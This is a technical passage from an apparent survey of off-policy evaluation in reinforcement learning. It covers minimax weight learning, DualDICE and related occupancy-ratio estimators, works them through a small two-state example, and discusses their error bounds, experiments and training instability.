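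The difference between the two equals the shortfall. Earlier analyses compared the algorithm's output with the optimal v and μ, so they averaged residuals over the wrong distribution. Avoiding this reduced the proven bound on the number of samples by a factor of |S|²/(1−γ)², where |S| is the number of states.

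## Finding the weights by testing the identity on many functions

The analyst has to learn the occupancy ratio w* from the data. As Liu and colleagues point out, standard methods for estimating the ratio of two distributions need samples from both, and the analyst has none from d^π. The analyst can instead use the telescoping identity. Its reward-free part holds for every trial function, so each function gives an equation that the correct weights must satisfy.

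### One equation for each test function

Under coverage, the reward-free equation becomes an equation about the data:

E_D[w*(q − γP^π q)] = (1−γ) E[q(s0,a0)] for every bounded q

Statisticians call equations of this kind moment conditions, because they constrain averages instead of values at single points. The analyst can estimate both sides from the data. A function q in this role is a test function. The amount by which a candidate w misses the equation is its imbalance on q:

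B(w,q) = (1−γ) E[q(s0,a0)] − E_D[w(q − γP^π q)]

The evaluation expression is then L(w,q) = E_D[w r] + B(w,q).

In the running example, let q be 1 at (1,a) and 0 elsewhere. Action a leads to state 1 half the time, so q − γP^π q is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 at (1,a) and −0.25 at (2,a). It is 0 at the pairs with action b. The right side is 0.5, and the correct weights give (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1)/4 = 0.5. The other three indicator functions work the same way:

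| q is 1 at | Condition on the weights | Imbalance of w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1,a) | 0.75 w(1,a) − 0.25 w(2,a) = 2 | 0.375 |
| (1,b) | w(1,b) = 0 | −0.25 |
| (2,a) | 0.75 w(2,a) − 0.25 w(1,a) − 0.5 w(1,b) − 0.5 w(2,b) = 0 | 0.125 |
| (2,b) | w(2,b) = 0 | −0.25 |

The only solution is 3, 0, 1, 0, which is w*. Every function of the four pairs is a combination of these indicators, so no further test adds information. The constant function q = 1 requires only that E_D[w] = 1. The weights w = 1 also satisfy this condition, so this test does not distinguish them from w*.

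Uehara and colleagues prove that the conditions determine w* in general if the data contain every pair, since only d^π satisfies the flow equation. Li, Li and Wu (2023), in *Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs*, prove a similar result for undiscounted tasks that end at a random time, such as board games. Their result assumes a finite expected episode length instead of a discount factor below 1.

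### State weights with a known logging policy

Liu and colleagues turned these conditions into an estimator in 2018. They split the ratio into a state part and an action part:

w*(s,a) = [d^π(s)/d^D(s)] × [π(a|s)/π0(a|s)]

Here π0 is the logging policy. The analyst computes the action part from the two policies and only has to learn the state part. In the running example, the state part is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 in state 1 and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 in state 2. If the logging policy chose each action half the time, the action part is 2 for a and 0 for b, and the products of the two parts are again 3, 0, 1, 0.

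The flow equation for the state part involves the average weight of the pairs that lead into a given state. In a continuous state space, a log rarely contains two transitions into exactly the same state, so the analyst cannot estimate that average one state at a time. Liu and colleagues instead multiplied the equation by a function of the state and averaged over all the data. They then searched for the weights that minimized the largest squared imbalance over a class of such functions. They also rescaled the weights to have mean 1. This is necessary without discounting, because the conditions then don't determine the scale, and they found that it also helped in the discounted case.

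The method was tested on a simulated taxi with 2,000 states, a pendulum and a traffic-light simulator. In the taxi problem without discounting, it did almost as well as averaging rewards over trajectories from the target policy. With discounting, longer trajectories increased the error of importance sampling but reduced the error of the new method. The logging policies were mixtures of the target policy and a slightly earlier version from the same training run, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method works on data from very different policies.

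The original formula needs the logging policy's action probabilities and also assumes that the data follow that policy's discounted occupancy. The running example violates this assumption because a policy that picks actions evenly would spend 0.625 of its discounted time in state 1, whereas half the data come from there. When the test function is the indicator of state 1, the original expression therefore equals −0.1875 for the correct weights instead of zero. Uehara and colleagues give a simpler expression that does not need the assumption, and it equals zero here.

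### Minimax weight learning

Omitting the action probabilities from this method would not work. If the test functions depend only on the state, the conditions hold for the occupancy of every policy, not just the target's. In the running example, the policy that always takes b has occupancy ratios 0, 2, 0, 2. These weights have zero imbalance on every function of the state, but they give an estimate of 1, which is that policy's return rather than the target's.

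Uehara and colleagues therefore used test functions of the state and action together, evaluated at a next action drawn from π. This is where the target policy enters, and the logging policy is no longer needed. They called the method minimax weight learning (MWL). Its derivation starts from the goal, which is to find weights that give the correct return:

E_D[w r] = (1−γ) E[Q^π(s0,a0)]

By the Bellman equation, the mean reward at each pair is Q^π − γP^π Q^π. Substituting this for r gives

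E_D[w(Q^π − γP^π Q^π)] = (1−γ) E[Q^π(s0,a0)]

This is the moment condition for the test function Q^π. The analyst doesn't know Q^π, but can choose a class F of test functions that probably contains it and ask for a small imbalance on all of them. With a second class W of candidate weights, the problem is

minimize over w in W: the maximum over f in F of B(w,f)²

In practice, sample averages replace the expectations, and the estimate of the return is the average of the logged rewards weighted by the solution ŵ. Squaring only makes the optimization easier. An analyst who knows the logging policy can use it by restricting W to products of a state function and the known action ratio.

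### Why a small imbalance means a small error

The error bound follows in two steps from the fact that L(w,Q^π) = J(π) for any bounded w. Since L is the weighted mean reward plus the imbalance,

J(π) − E_D[w r] = B(w,Q^π)

So the error of the estimate equals the imbalance on one function, Q^π. For w = 1 in the running example, the indicator imbalances combine to 0.5 × 0.375 − 1.75 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.125 − 1.75 × 0.25 = −0.5, which is the true return, 0.25, minus the plain average, 0.75.

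For the second step, suppose that Q^π lies in the convex hull of F. This means that Q^π = Σ λ_i f_i for some test functions f_i and nonnegative coefficients λ_i that add up to 1. The imbalance is linear in the test function, so

|B(w,Q^π)| ≤ Σ λ_i |B(w,f_i)| ≤ max over f in F of |B(w,f)|

The error in the return is therefore at most the worst imbalance over the test class. Because ŵ minimizes that imbalance, its error is at most the smallest worst imbalance that any w in W achieves, which is zero if W contains w*.

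If Q^π is a linear combination of test functions but not in their convex hull, the bound is multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. With the four indicators as test functions, that sum is 0.5 + 1.75 + 1.5 + 1.75 = 5.5, so the bound for w = 1 is 5.5 × 0.375 ≈ 2.06, about four times the actual error. If F only approximates Q^π, the bound has an extra term for the imbalance on the part of Q^π that F misses.

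With n logged transitions, Uehara and colleagues bound the error, up to a constant factor, by the sum of three terms. The first is the smallest worst-case imbalance that any w in W achieves. The second is the Rademacher complexity of the products w(γf(s',a') − f(s,a)), which measures how well the best product can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the data. The third is C_f C_w √(log(1/δ)/n), where C_f and C_w bound the test functions and weights and δ is the allowed probability of failure. A larger F is more likely to contain Q^π but can raise all three terms.

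### Kernel test classes

A minimum over a maximum is hard to compute in general. If the test functions are neural networks, the analyst has to train two opposing networks, as in a generative adversarial network. If the test functions come from a kernel's function space instead, the maximum has a formula, and the analyst only has to compute the minimum.

A kernel K(x,y) scores how similar two pairs x and y are. Weighted sums of the functions K(x,·), together with their limits, form a space with an inner product for which f(x) = ⟨f, K(x,·)⟩. Let F be all functions in this space with norm at most 1. Each value of f in the imbalance is an inner product, so the whole imbalance is one as well:

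B(w,f) = ⟨f, g⟩, with g = (1−γ) E[K(x0,·)] − E_D[w(x)(K(x,·) − γK(x',·))]

Here x0 is a start pair, x a logged pair, and x' the next pair with its action drawn from π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest squared inner product with a function of norm at most 1 is ⟨g,g⟩. Expanding it gives

max B(w,f)² = (1−γ)² E[K(x0,y0)] − 2(1−γ) E[w(x)(K(x,x0) − γK(x',x0))] + E[w(x)w(y)(K(x,y) − γK(x',y) − γK(x,y') + γ²K(x',y'))]

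where y0, y and y' come from independent draws. The only unknown left is w, and the expression is quadratic in it.

The simplest kernel is 1 if two pairs are identical and 0 otherwise. Then the values of g are the indicator imbalances, and the maximum for w = 1 in the running example is 0.375² + 0.25² + 0.125² + 0.25² ≈ 0.28. For continuous states, Liu and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel and a neural network for the weights. They set the kernel's width to the median distance between observed states. The double average runs over all pairs of transitions, so 10,000 transitions produce 100 million terms.

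When γ = 0, the expression compares the reweighted data directly with the start pairs. Uehara and colleagues note that MWL then reduces to kernel mean matching, an established method for reweighting one sample to resemble another.

### The linear case and LSTDQ

The problem also has an explicit solution when both classes are linear. Let φ(s,a) be a vector of fixed features, and let w = φᵀα and f = φᵀβ for coefficient vectors α and β. Define the matrix

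A = E_D[φ (φ − γP^π φ)ᵀ]

The imbalance is then ((1−γ)E[φ(s0,a0)] − Aᵀα)ᵀβ. It is zero for every β exactly when

Aᵀα = (1−γ) E[φ(s0,a0)]

This is a system with as many equations as unknowns, and it has one solution if A is invertible.

Least-squares temporal-difference learning for Q-functions (LSTDQ), an older method by Lagoudakis and Parr, fits a value function q = φᵀθ with the same features. It chooses θ so that the residuals have zero average product with every feature, which gives Aθ = E_D[φ r]. Substituting the two solutions shows that the estimates of the return are identical:

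E_D[rφ]ᵀα = (1−γ) E[φ(s0,a0)]ᵀ A⁻¹ E_D[φ r] = (1−γ) E[φ(s0,a0)]ᵀθ

The left side is the weighted mean reward, and the right side is the fitted value at the start. The algebra also works with sample averages, so the two sides are equal on every dataset.

Suppose the features in the running example are a constant and the indicator of (1,a). The weights are then 2.8 at (1,a) and 0.4 at the other pairs, and the weighted mean reward is 3 × 0.4/4 = 0.3. LSTDQ with the same features gives q(1,a) = 0.6, so its estimate is also 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Both estimates differ from the true return of 0.25 because these features can represent neither w* nor Q^π. Adding a third feature, the indicator of action b, lets them represent both and makes the estimate exact. Representing either w* or Q^π would have been enough, provided that A is invertible.

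That proviso matters because Jiang and Xie show that the error in θ is at most the sampling error in the equations divided by the smallest singular value of A. If the data come from the target policy's own long-run distribution, the discount factor helps keep this value away from zero. Little is known about how the value behaves with other data. It is zero if two features are redundant, and it changes when the analyst rescales the features, so it is a poor measure of how well the data cover the target policy.

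If there are finitely many pairs and each has its own feature, both methods give the same answer as a model that estimates every transition probability by its observed frequency. Uehara and colleagues prove that in this case the variance of the estimate, multiplied by n, approaches

E_D[w*² (r + γQ^π(s',a') − Q^π)²]

with Q^π(s',a') averaged over the target policy's actions. This is the lowest value possible for a broad class of estimators. In the running example, the standard error with 1,000 transitions is 0.0125, the same as if the analyst knew both w* and Q^π. Weighting the rewards by the exact w* would give 0.0137. The learned weights do slightly better because they also adjust for the transitions that happened to occur in the sample.

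Liu and colleagues' state weights do not reach this limit even though they use more information, and MWL was clearly more accurate than those weights in Uehara and colleagues' own taxi experiment. But the theory applies to large samples, and Uehara and colleagues leave open whether knowing the action probabilities helps when data are scarce.

### Useful weights other than w*

The error in the return depends only on the imbalance on Q^π, so accurate evaluation doesn't require w*. If F contains only Q^π, the only condition is E_D[w r] = J(π), which many weights satisfy. One is the constant J(π) divided by the average logged reward, which is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 in the running example. This weight has the wrong mean and is the same for actions a and b, yet it gives the correct return. Its standard error at 1,000 transitions is 0.0046, lower than that of w*.

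This is a limiting case, since the analyst does not know Q^π, but it shows that a smaller test class leaves more freedom to choose simple weights with low variance. Uehara and colleagues also describe a more practical case. Suppose both policies ignore some details of the state, and those details affect neither the rewards nor how the other details change. If the test functions ignore them too, the analyst can use the ratio of visits to groups of equivalent states, which may be much smoother than the ratio for single states.

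Such weights, however, are tied to one reward function. Suppose the reward in the running example is 1 at (1,a) and 0 elsewhere. The return is now 0.75, the occupancy of (1,a). The correct weights give this value, but the constant weight 1/3 gives 1/12. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) point out in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that w* depends on the target policy and the transitions but not on the reward, so one accurate estimate of w* can be used to evaluate the policy under many rewards.

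To guarantee this accuracy, the test class must contain the value functions for many rewards. Liu and colleagues worked out which ones for state weights, and Li, Li and Wu did so for state-action pairs. For a given pair x, let f_x be the value function for a reward of 1 at x and 0 elsewhere. Then f_x − γP^π f_x is the indicator of x, and

B(w,f_x) = d^π(x) − w(x) d^D(x)

The imbalance is therefore the error in the estimated occupancy of x. For x = (1,a), f_x is 1.5 at (1,a). The imbalance of w = 1 is then 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.25 = 0.5, which is the difference between the occupancy of 0.75 and the data share of 0.25. If F contains f_x and −f_x for every pair x, the worst imbalance bounds the error in every occupancy.

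### Test classes that are too small or too rich

Bad weights can pass the test if the class of test functions is too small. For example, w = 1 passes when the class contains only the constant function. Van der Laan and Kallus stress that the class determines which errors an analyst can detect, and that small imbalances on the tested functions imply nothing about imbalances on other functions unless the class satisfies a further richness condition.

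A very rich class has the opposite problem. Uehara and colleagues show that step-wise importance sampling is a special case of MWL in which the state is the entire history and F contains all functions of histories. The only weights that pass every test are then the cumulative products of action ratios, so the estimator again suffers from the curse of horizon.

Giving the weights too much freedom causes a different problem. *Projected State-action Balancing Weights for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qi and Wong, 2021) starts from covariate balancing, a method for estimating treatment effects that assigns each person a weight so that weighted averages of characteristics such as age match between groups. The direct counterpart in off-policy evaluation assigns a separate weight to each logged transition. It makes the weights as even as possible while keeping the imbalance on each of K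 basis functions within a set tolerance, because exact balance is hard to achieve when K is large.

The resulting weights depend on the next state, even though w* does not, so the argument for using a sampled next pair in place of the average P^π q no longer holds. In the running example, suppose we choose the weights with the smallest mean squared distance from 1 that have zero imbalance on all four indicators, computed with sampled next states. Transitions from (1,a) then get a weight of 2.4 if they lead to state 1 and 3.2 if they lead to state 2. For transitions from (2,a), the weights are 0.8 and 1.6. These weights satisfy every test exactly, but even with unlimited data the estimated return is 0.3 instead of 0.25.

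One remedy is to choose the weights from a class of functions of the state and action, as MWL does. Wang and colleagues instead estimate P^π q for each basis function q by regressing the value of q at the next state-action pair on the current pair, and then balance the data with these estimates. The weights no longer depend on the next state, and finding them is a convex problem. Their theory also covers data from a few people observed for a long time. Their motivating example was a set of records from six people with type 1 diabetes, each with a few thousand decision points.

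All these methods require choices, such as the width of a kernel, the size of a network or the tolerance on an imbalance. In ordinary regression, an analyst would compare the options by prediction error on held-out data. Van der Laan and Kallus note that there is no standard equivalent here, because the data contain no observed values of w*. The imbalance can also be small on the training data but large in the population.

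*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* applies the moment conditions a second time, to validation data. It takes a finite list of fitted ratios, builds the test functions from these candidates, and selects the ratio whose largest imbalance is smallest. The analysis assumes that every candidate is within a constant factor of w* on the state-action pairs the target policy visits and zero elsewhere. This excludes w = 1 in the running example, since the target policy never takes b.

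## DualDICE: reading the weights off an auxiliary function

Minimax weight learning searches over weights directly and checks each candidate on many test functions. DualDICE (dual stationary distribution correction estimation), an earlier method by Nachum and colleagues, searches for a single auxiliary function ν of state-action pairs. At the solution, ν − γP^πν equals the occupancy ratio w* at each pair.

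### A minimization problem solved by w*

The derivation starts from a problem with a known answer. Over all bounded functions x of pairs,

minimize ½E_D[x²] − E_{d^π}[x]

Each pair contributes ½d^D x² − d^π x, and no term links one pair to another, so we can minimize each contribution separately. Each is a parabola with its minimum at x = d^π/d^D, which is w*. In the running example, (1,a) contributes 0.125x² − 0.75x, which has its minimum at x = 3. The data must cover every pair the target policy visits, because a missing pair would contribute only −d^π x, which falls without limit as x grows.

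Statisticians had already used problems of this form to estimate ratios of distributions, but here the analyst has no samples from d^π for computing the second average.

### The change of variables

Nachum and colleagues replace x by the reward-free difference of another function:

x = ν − γP^πν

This is the Bellman equation with x as the reward, so ν is the value function the target policy would have if each pair paid x. Every bounded x has exactly one such bounded ν, and searching over ν is therefore the same as searching over x. The reward-free part of the telescoping identity then removes d^π:

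E_{d^π}[x] = E_{d^π}[ν − γP^πν] = (1−γ) E[ν(s0,a0)]

The problem becomes one of minimizing

G(ν) = ½E_D[(ν − γP^πν)²] − (1−γ) E[ν(s0,a0)]

Both averages are now over distributions we can sample from. The first term alone is smallest at ν = 0. The second term pushes ν up at the initial states, and the minimum balances the two.

The running example shows how the occupancy gets into a formula that does not mention it. Let x1 and x2 be the differences at (1,a) and (2,a). From either pair, the process moves to (1,a) or (2,a) with equal probability. Solving the two equations for ν gives ν(1,a) = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2. The normalized start value is half of that, 0.75x1 + 0.25x2, and its coefficients are the occupancies of the two pairs. So

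G = (x1² + x2² + x3² + x4²)/8 − 0.75x1 − 0.25x2

where x3 and x4 are the differences at the pairs with action b. The minimum is at x1 = 3, x2 = 1 and x3 = x4 = 0.

| Pair | ν | γP^π ν | Difference | w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,a) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| (1,b) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (2,a) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (2,b) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The objective there is 0.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.25. Since the differences equal w*, weighting the rewards by them gives the correct return, 0.25.

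The optimal ν is the target policy's value function when the reward is w*. It is therefore high at state-action pairs from which the policy later visits pairs that the data underrepresent. It does not depend on the actual rewards and is very different from Q^π, which is 0.5 at (1,a) and 1.5 at (2,a).

Uehara and colleagues linked DualDICE to their own method, MWL, by differentiating G. If ν is optimal, a small step from ν in the direction of any function f leaves G unchanged to first order. This gives MWL's moment condition for f, with ν − γP^πν as the weights.

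*GenDICE* (2020) points out that the change of variables works only for γ below 1. Without discounting, ν − P^πν has mean zero under the target policy's long-run distribution d^π. The occupancy ratio w* has mean E_D[w*²] under d^π, which is at least 1, so no bounded ν can satisfy ν − P^πν = w*.

Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, derived DualDICE's objective without the substitution. They minimized the average of ½(d/d^D)² over the data, subject to the distribution d satisfying the flow equation. Only d^π satisfies that equation, so the quantity being minimized doesn't affect the solution and can be chosen to make the computation convenient. Up to sign, ν gives the Lagrange multiplier for the flow constraint at each state-action pair.

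### The double-sampling problem

G(ν) contains the square of an average. P^πν at a pair is a mean over all possible next pairs, but in a continuous state space the log usually holds only one transition from each pair. Using the single sampled value in place of the mean changes the problem, because

E[(ν(s,a) − γν(s',a'))² | s,a] = (ν − γP^πν)² + γ² Var[ν(s',a') | s,a]

The same thing happens when an analyst fits a value function by minimizing squared residuals, and *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this decomposition for that setting. This is why the sampled residuals of Q^π at (1,a) in the running example, −0.25 and 0.25, have a mean of zero but a mean square of 0.0625. More data does not lower the mean square, since every further transition from that pair also has a squared residual of 0.0625.

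In DualDICE, the extra variance term favors functions that take similar values at all the possible next pairs. Minimizing the objective with sampled differences gives ν(1,a) = 4.8 and ν(2,a) = 3.2 instead of 5 and 3. The expected differences are then 2.8 and 1.2, so the estimated return is 1.2/4 = 0.3 instead of 0.25, even with unlimited data. The sampled differences equal the faulty weights that covariate balancing gives when it assigns each transition its own weight, because the two optimization problems are duals.

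Drawing two independent next states from the same state-action pair would remove the bias. The product of the two sampled differences has the right mean, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. For the residuals of Q^π, the four equally likely products are 0.0625 twice and −0.0625 twice, so their mean is zero. This remedy, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Baird, gives the double-sampling problem its name. It requires a simulator or an environment that the analyst can return to an earlier state. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) notes that nobody can build a source of such repeated draws from logged data.

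The difficulty comes only from the next state, because the analyst knows the target policy and can average over as many next actions as needed. With few states, the log contains many transitions from each state-action pair, and averaging ν over their next states and actions approximates P^πν well. If the environment is deterministic, one next state is enough.

Temporal-difference learning avoids the squared objective by treating the next value as fixed while it adjusts the current one. But *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) notes that these updates can diverge even in very small processes. According to Nachum and Dai, many papers use the single next state despite the bias.

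### Replacing the square by straight lines

DualDICE uses Fenchel duality, which writes a convex curve as the upper edge of a family of straight lines. For the square,

½x² = max over ζ of (xζ − ½ζ²)

For a fixed number ζ, the expression in parentheses is a line in x that touches the parabola at x = ζ and lies below it everywhere else. Lines cause no bias, because averaging a line's values at several samples gives its value at the samples' average.

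The maximum belongs at each pair, which means choosing one number for every pair, or in other words a function ζ(s,a). Optimization theorists call this exchange of a maximum inside an average for a maximum over functions outside it the interchangeability principle. Since ζ stays fixed while the next state varies, a sampled difference can replace the expected one:

G(ν,ζ) = E_D[ζ(s,a)(ν(s,a) − γν(s',a')) − ½ζ(s,a)²] − (1−γ) E[ν(s0,a0)]

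DualDICE minimizes this over ν and maximizes it over ζ. Such a problem is called a saddle-point problem.

ζ must not depend on the next state. With the earlier residuals of −0.25 and 0.25, any single ζ gives an average of −½ζ², whose maximum is 0, the correct answer, at ζ = 0. If ζ could differ between the two outcomes, maximizing would set it to −0.25 for one and 0.25 for the other. The average would then be ½ × 0.0625, and the bias would return.

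*SBEED* (2017) had already used the same two steps, the conjugate of the square and the interchangeability principle, to learn policies and value functions. In DualDICE, the second function, ζ, also gives the weight at each state-action pair. For any ν, the best ζ is ν − γP^πν, so ζ equals w* at the solution. Computing the weight from ν instead would again require an average over next states.

In terms of the imbalance B from minimax weight learning, the objective is

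G(ν,ζ) = −B(ζ,ν) − ½E_D[ζ²]

Here ζ acts as the weights and ν as the test function. If ζ has a nonzero imbalance on some function, the minimization over ν can make G arbitrarily low by using larger and larger multiples of that function. Only w* has zero imbalance on every function, so the term −½E_D[ζ²] does not change the solution when ν is unrestricted.

### The algorithm

With a neural network for each function, the procedure is a short loop:

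1. Draw a batch of transitions (s,a,s') from the log and a batch of start states s0.
2. Draw an action a' from the target policy at each s' and an action a0 at each s0.
3. Compute G(ν,ζ) as an average over the batches.
4. Change the parameters of ν by a small step that lowers G.
5. Change the parameters of ζ by a small step that raises G.

After a set number of rounds, the analyst discards ν and estimates the return as the average of ζ(s,a)r over the log. The loop uses neither rewards nor the logging policy's action probabilities.

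In a finite process with one parameter per pair, step 4 changes ν at each pair in proportion to the imbalance of ζ on that pair's indicator. Suppose ζ starts at 1 everywhere in the running example. Its imbalance is positive on the indicators of the pairs with action a and negative on the other two, so ν rises at the pairs with action a and falls at the others. Step 5 then moves ζ toward the new differences of ν, which raises the weight at (1,a), where the starting value of 1 was far too low.

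*Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves that if ν and ζ are both linear in the same features, DualDICE gives the same estimate as fitted Q evaluation, an older method that repeatedly regresses the reward plus the discounted next value on the current state-action pair. The estimates match because the linear equations for zero imbalance already determine ζ, so the penalty on its size doesn't change the solution. With a constant and the indicator of (1,a) as features, DualDICE therefore returns 0.3 in the running example, as LSTDQ and minimax weight learning do.

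### Other convex penalties

The square is only one choice. For a general convex function f, the first problem is to minimize E_D[f(x)] − E_{d^π}[x], and its solution satisfies f'(x) = w* at each pair. The change of variables works as before, and the saddle-point objective becomes

G(ν,ζ) = E_D[ζ(s,a)(ν(s,a) − γν(s',a')) − f*(ζ(s,a))] − (1−γ) E[ν(s0,a0)]

Here f* is the convex conjugate of f, defined by f*(ζ) = max over x of (xζ − f(x)). The optimal ζ is still w*, but the differences of ν are now a transformed version of w*. The range of f' must include every possible weight.

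Nachum and colleagues tested power functions f(x) = |x|^p/p, whose conjugates are |ζ|^q/q with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p = 1.5, q is 3 and the difference at each pair is the square of the weight. In the running example, the differences are 9 at (1,a) and 1 at (2,a), so ν is 14 at (1,a), 6 at (2,a) and 3 at the other two pairs. ζ again equals the weights 3, 0, 1 and 0.

With exact optimization, every valid f leads to the same weights. When the two functions are networks trained for a limited number of steps, the choice of f affects how easily they reach the solution. Setting p = 1.5 penalizes large weights more than the quadratic version does. A weight of 3, for example, incurs a penalty of 9 rather than 4.5.

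### The error bound

For the quadratic version, Nachum and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the estimated return, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

approximation error + optimization error + 1/√N

where N is the number of logged transitions. The proof assumes coverage with bounded weights, bounded rewards and independent transitions. The paper notes that it extends to a single long trajectory whose distant parts are nearly independent.

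The approximation error depends on what the two function classes can represent. The class for ν should contain a function close to the optimal one. The proof requires the class for ζ to approximate w* well and also to match the differences of whichever ν the optimization finds. Larger classes reduce this error but make the optimization harder.

This part of the bound can be pessimistic. Suppose that in the running example ν may only be a multiple of Q^π, while ζ is unrestricted. No multiple has w* as its difference, and the best one, Q^π/3, gives weights of 0 at (1,a) and 1/3 elsewhere. The weight is zero at the pair where the target policy spends three quarters of its discounted time, but the estimate is (1/3) × 0.75 = 0.25, which is the correct return. This happens because, as with minimax weight learning, the error in the return equals the imbalance on Q^π, and minimizing over multiples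 of Q^π makes that imbalance zero.

The optimization error is the distance between the functions that training produces and the exact solution for the given data. For functions linear in fixed features, the paper proves that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps of stochastic gradient descent with decreasing step sizes. A variant that reduces gradient noise makes the error shrink exponentially. Both results require non-redundant features and a full-rank matrix linking ν to ζ. The paper leaves the size of this error for neural networks as an open problem.

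The last term comes from the finite sample. The bound is on the squared error, so the guarantee for the typical error shrinks as N^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as much data. The bound for minimax weight learning is on the error itself and shrinks as 1/√n, which means 4 times as much data is enough to halve it. The hidden constants also grow quickly with the discount factor. One of them, for noise in the rewards, contains ((1+γ)/(1−γ))², which is 9 at γ = 0.5 and about 39,600 at γ = 0.99.

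### The 2019 experiments

The original tests were all simulations. The researchers ran each one with 20 random seeds and plotted medians with the 25th and 75th percentiles. Medians can hide occasional failed runs, but Nachum and colleagues report that plots of means and standard errors were similar.

The first test used the taxi problem from Liu and colleagues, with γ = 0.995. The state space is small enough to solve for ν exactly with matrix operations, so optimization error does not affect the comparison. DualDICE was about as accurate as their kernel method. To make the two methods comparable, however, the test used a version of DualDICE in which ν depends only on the state, and this version needs the logging policy's action probabilities. The experiment therefore supports DualDICE's objective but does not test its main practical advantage, that it works when the logging policy is unknown.

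Two control tasks did test it, with a neural network for each function:

| | Cartpole | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Task | balance a pole on a moving cart | move a simulated arm to a target point |
| Actions | discrete | continuous |
| Log | 200 episodes of 250 steps | 1,000 episodes of 40 steps |
| Target policy | trained policy with 30% random actions | trained policy with noise of standard deviation 0.1 |
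| Most distant logging policy | 45% random actions | noise of standard deviation 0.4 |
| Average reward per step, target | about 0.8 | about −0.12 |
| Average reward per step, that logging policy | about 0.1 | about −0.50 |

DualDICE was compared mainly with COP-TD, an earlier method that learns the ratio for each state from the ratios of the states before it. Each COP-TD update multiplies by the target policy's probability of the action divided by the logging policy's. DualDICE came close to the true values on both tasks, Cartpole and Reacher, and became more accurate as the logging policy approached the target. COP-TD came close only on Cartpole, and only when the two policies were similar. On Reacher, it was too unstable to learn anything useful. It did worse still when it had to estimate the logging policy from the data.

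The main comparison also included weighted step-wise importance sampling. An appendix added two tasks, a two-link swinging arm and a pendulum, and three baselines: a doubly robust estimator built on importance sampling, a learned model of the environment, and a value function fitted by minimizing Bellman errors. DualDICE continued to do well. The baselines did reasonably well on the arm, which has discrete actions, but worse on the pendulum, which has continuous ones.

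Nachum and colleagues chose the penalty's exponent by testing 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 in a third environment, a 10 × 10 grid with a reward that increases toward one corner. An exponent of 1.5 was consistently the best, often by a wide margin. They used it for the two control tasks and left the question of why it works best for future work. The DualDICE implementation in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) still uses 1.5, trains for 10,000 steps and averages the last four saved versions of ζ.

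The DualDICE experiments leave out the kernel method of Liu and colleagues on the control tasks, because no suitable kernel was readily available. They also leave out minimax weight learning, which did not yet exist. Uehara and colleagues later compared it with DualDICE on Cartpole. None of the DualDICE experiments used a real-world log. A hyperparameter search set the learning rates for the control tasks, but an analyst with only a log has no true return to check such a search against.

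### Why training can still be unstable

Fenchel duality removes the bias but turns the minimization into a minimax problem over two functions, ν and ζ. The objective's only curvature comes from the penalty on ζ, so for a fixed ζ it is linear in ν and has no minimum. The training loop therefore can't finish minimizing over ν before it updates ζ.

A process with a single state and a single action shows what that penalty does. Here w* = 1, and the objective is

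G(ν,ζ) = (1−γ)νζ − ½ζ² − (1−γ)ν

The middle term, −½ζ², damps the tendency of gradient steps to circle the solution. Without it, each step would change ν in proportion to the error in ζ, and ζ in proportion to the error in ν, so the two would circle the solution and, with steps of finite size, drift slowly away from it. *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) explains that when neither function has a penalty, gradient steps may not converge, even in finite processes, because the objective lacks curvature.

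The damping weakens as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the solution of the one-state problem is ζ = 1 and ν = 100. With a step size of 0.1, plain gradient steps bring ζ close to 0.01ν fairly quickly, but ν then takes about 69,000 steps to halve its remaining distance from 100. Adam, the optimizer in the 2019 experiments, rescales each step and can move faster, but it still has to reach the same large ν.

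The same problem arises in any process, because the average of the optimal ν at the start is E_D[w*²]/(1−γ), which is at least 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.995, this average is at least 200, while the weights average 1, so the weights are small differences between large numbers. A 1% error in ν at one state-action pair changes the weight there by about 2 if the next pairs do not share the error.

With neural networks, the objective is no longer linear in the parameters of ν or concave in those of ζ, so the convergence proofs do not apply. The training loop also does not constrain ζ to be nonnegative or to average 1, although w* has both properties. The 2026 implementation lets ζ take negative values. All 100 of its training runs in each environment finished without crashing, but this does not show that the weights were accurate.

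Che, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *AVG-DICE*, write that methods of this kind lack convergence guarantees and train less stably because they adjust several functions at once. The claim about convergence is too strong for linear functions, which the 2019 proof covers, but it holds for the networks used in practice. They also describe GenDICE, a later related method, as more stable than DualDICE at high discount factors.

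## One linear program behind the weight estimators

DualDICE, minimax weight learning and later ratio methods are derived differently, but each trains a weight function against a second function with nearly the same objective. Yang and colleagues explained this similarity by showing that, for a fixed target policy, the flow equation and the Bellman equation are the constraints of two linear programs that are duals of each other. The evaluation expression L(w,q) is their Lagrangian, and the methods differ mainly in what they add to it to stabilize training.

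### Two programs with one feasible point each

The first program searches over occupancies:

maximize Σ d·r subject to d = (1−γ) d0 + γ (P^π)ᵀ d

The second searches over value functions:

minimize (1−γ) E[q(s0,a0)] subject to q = r + γP^π q

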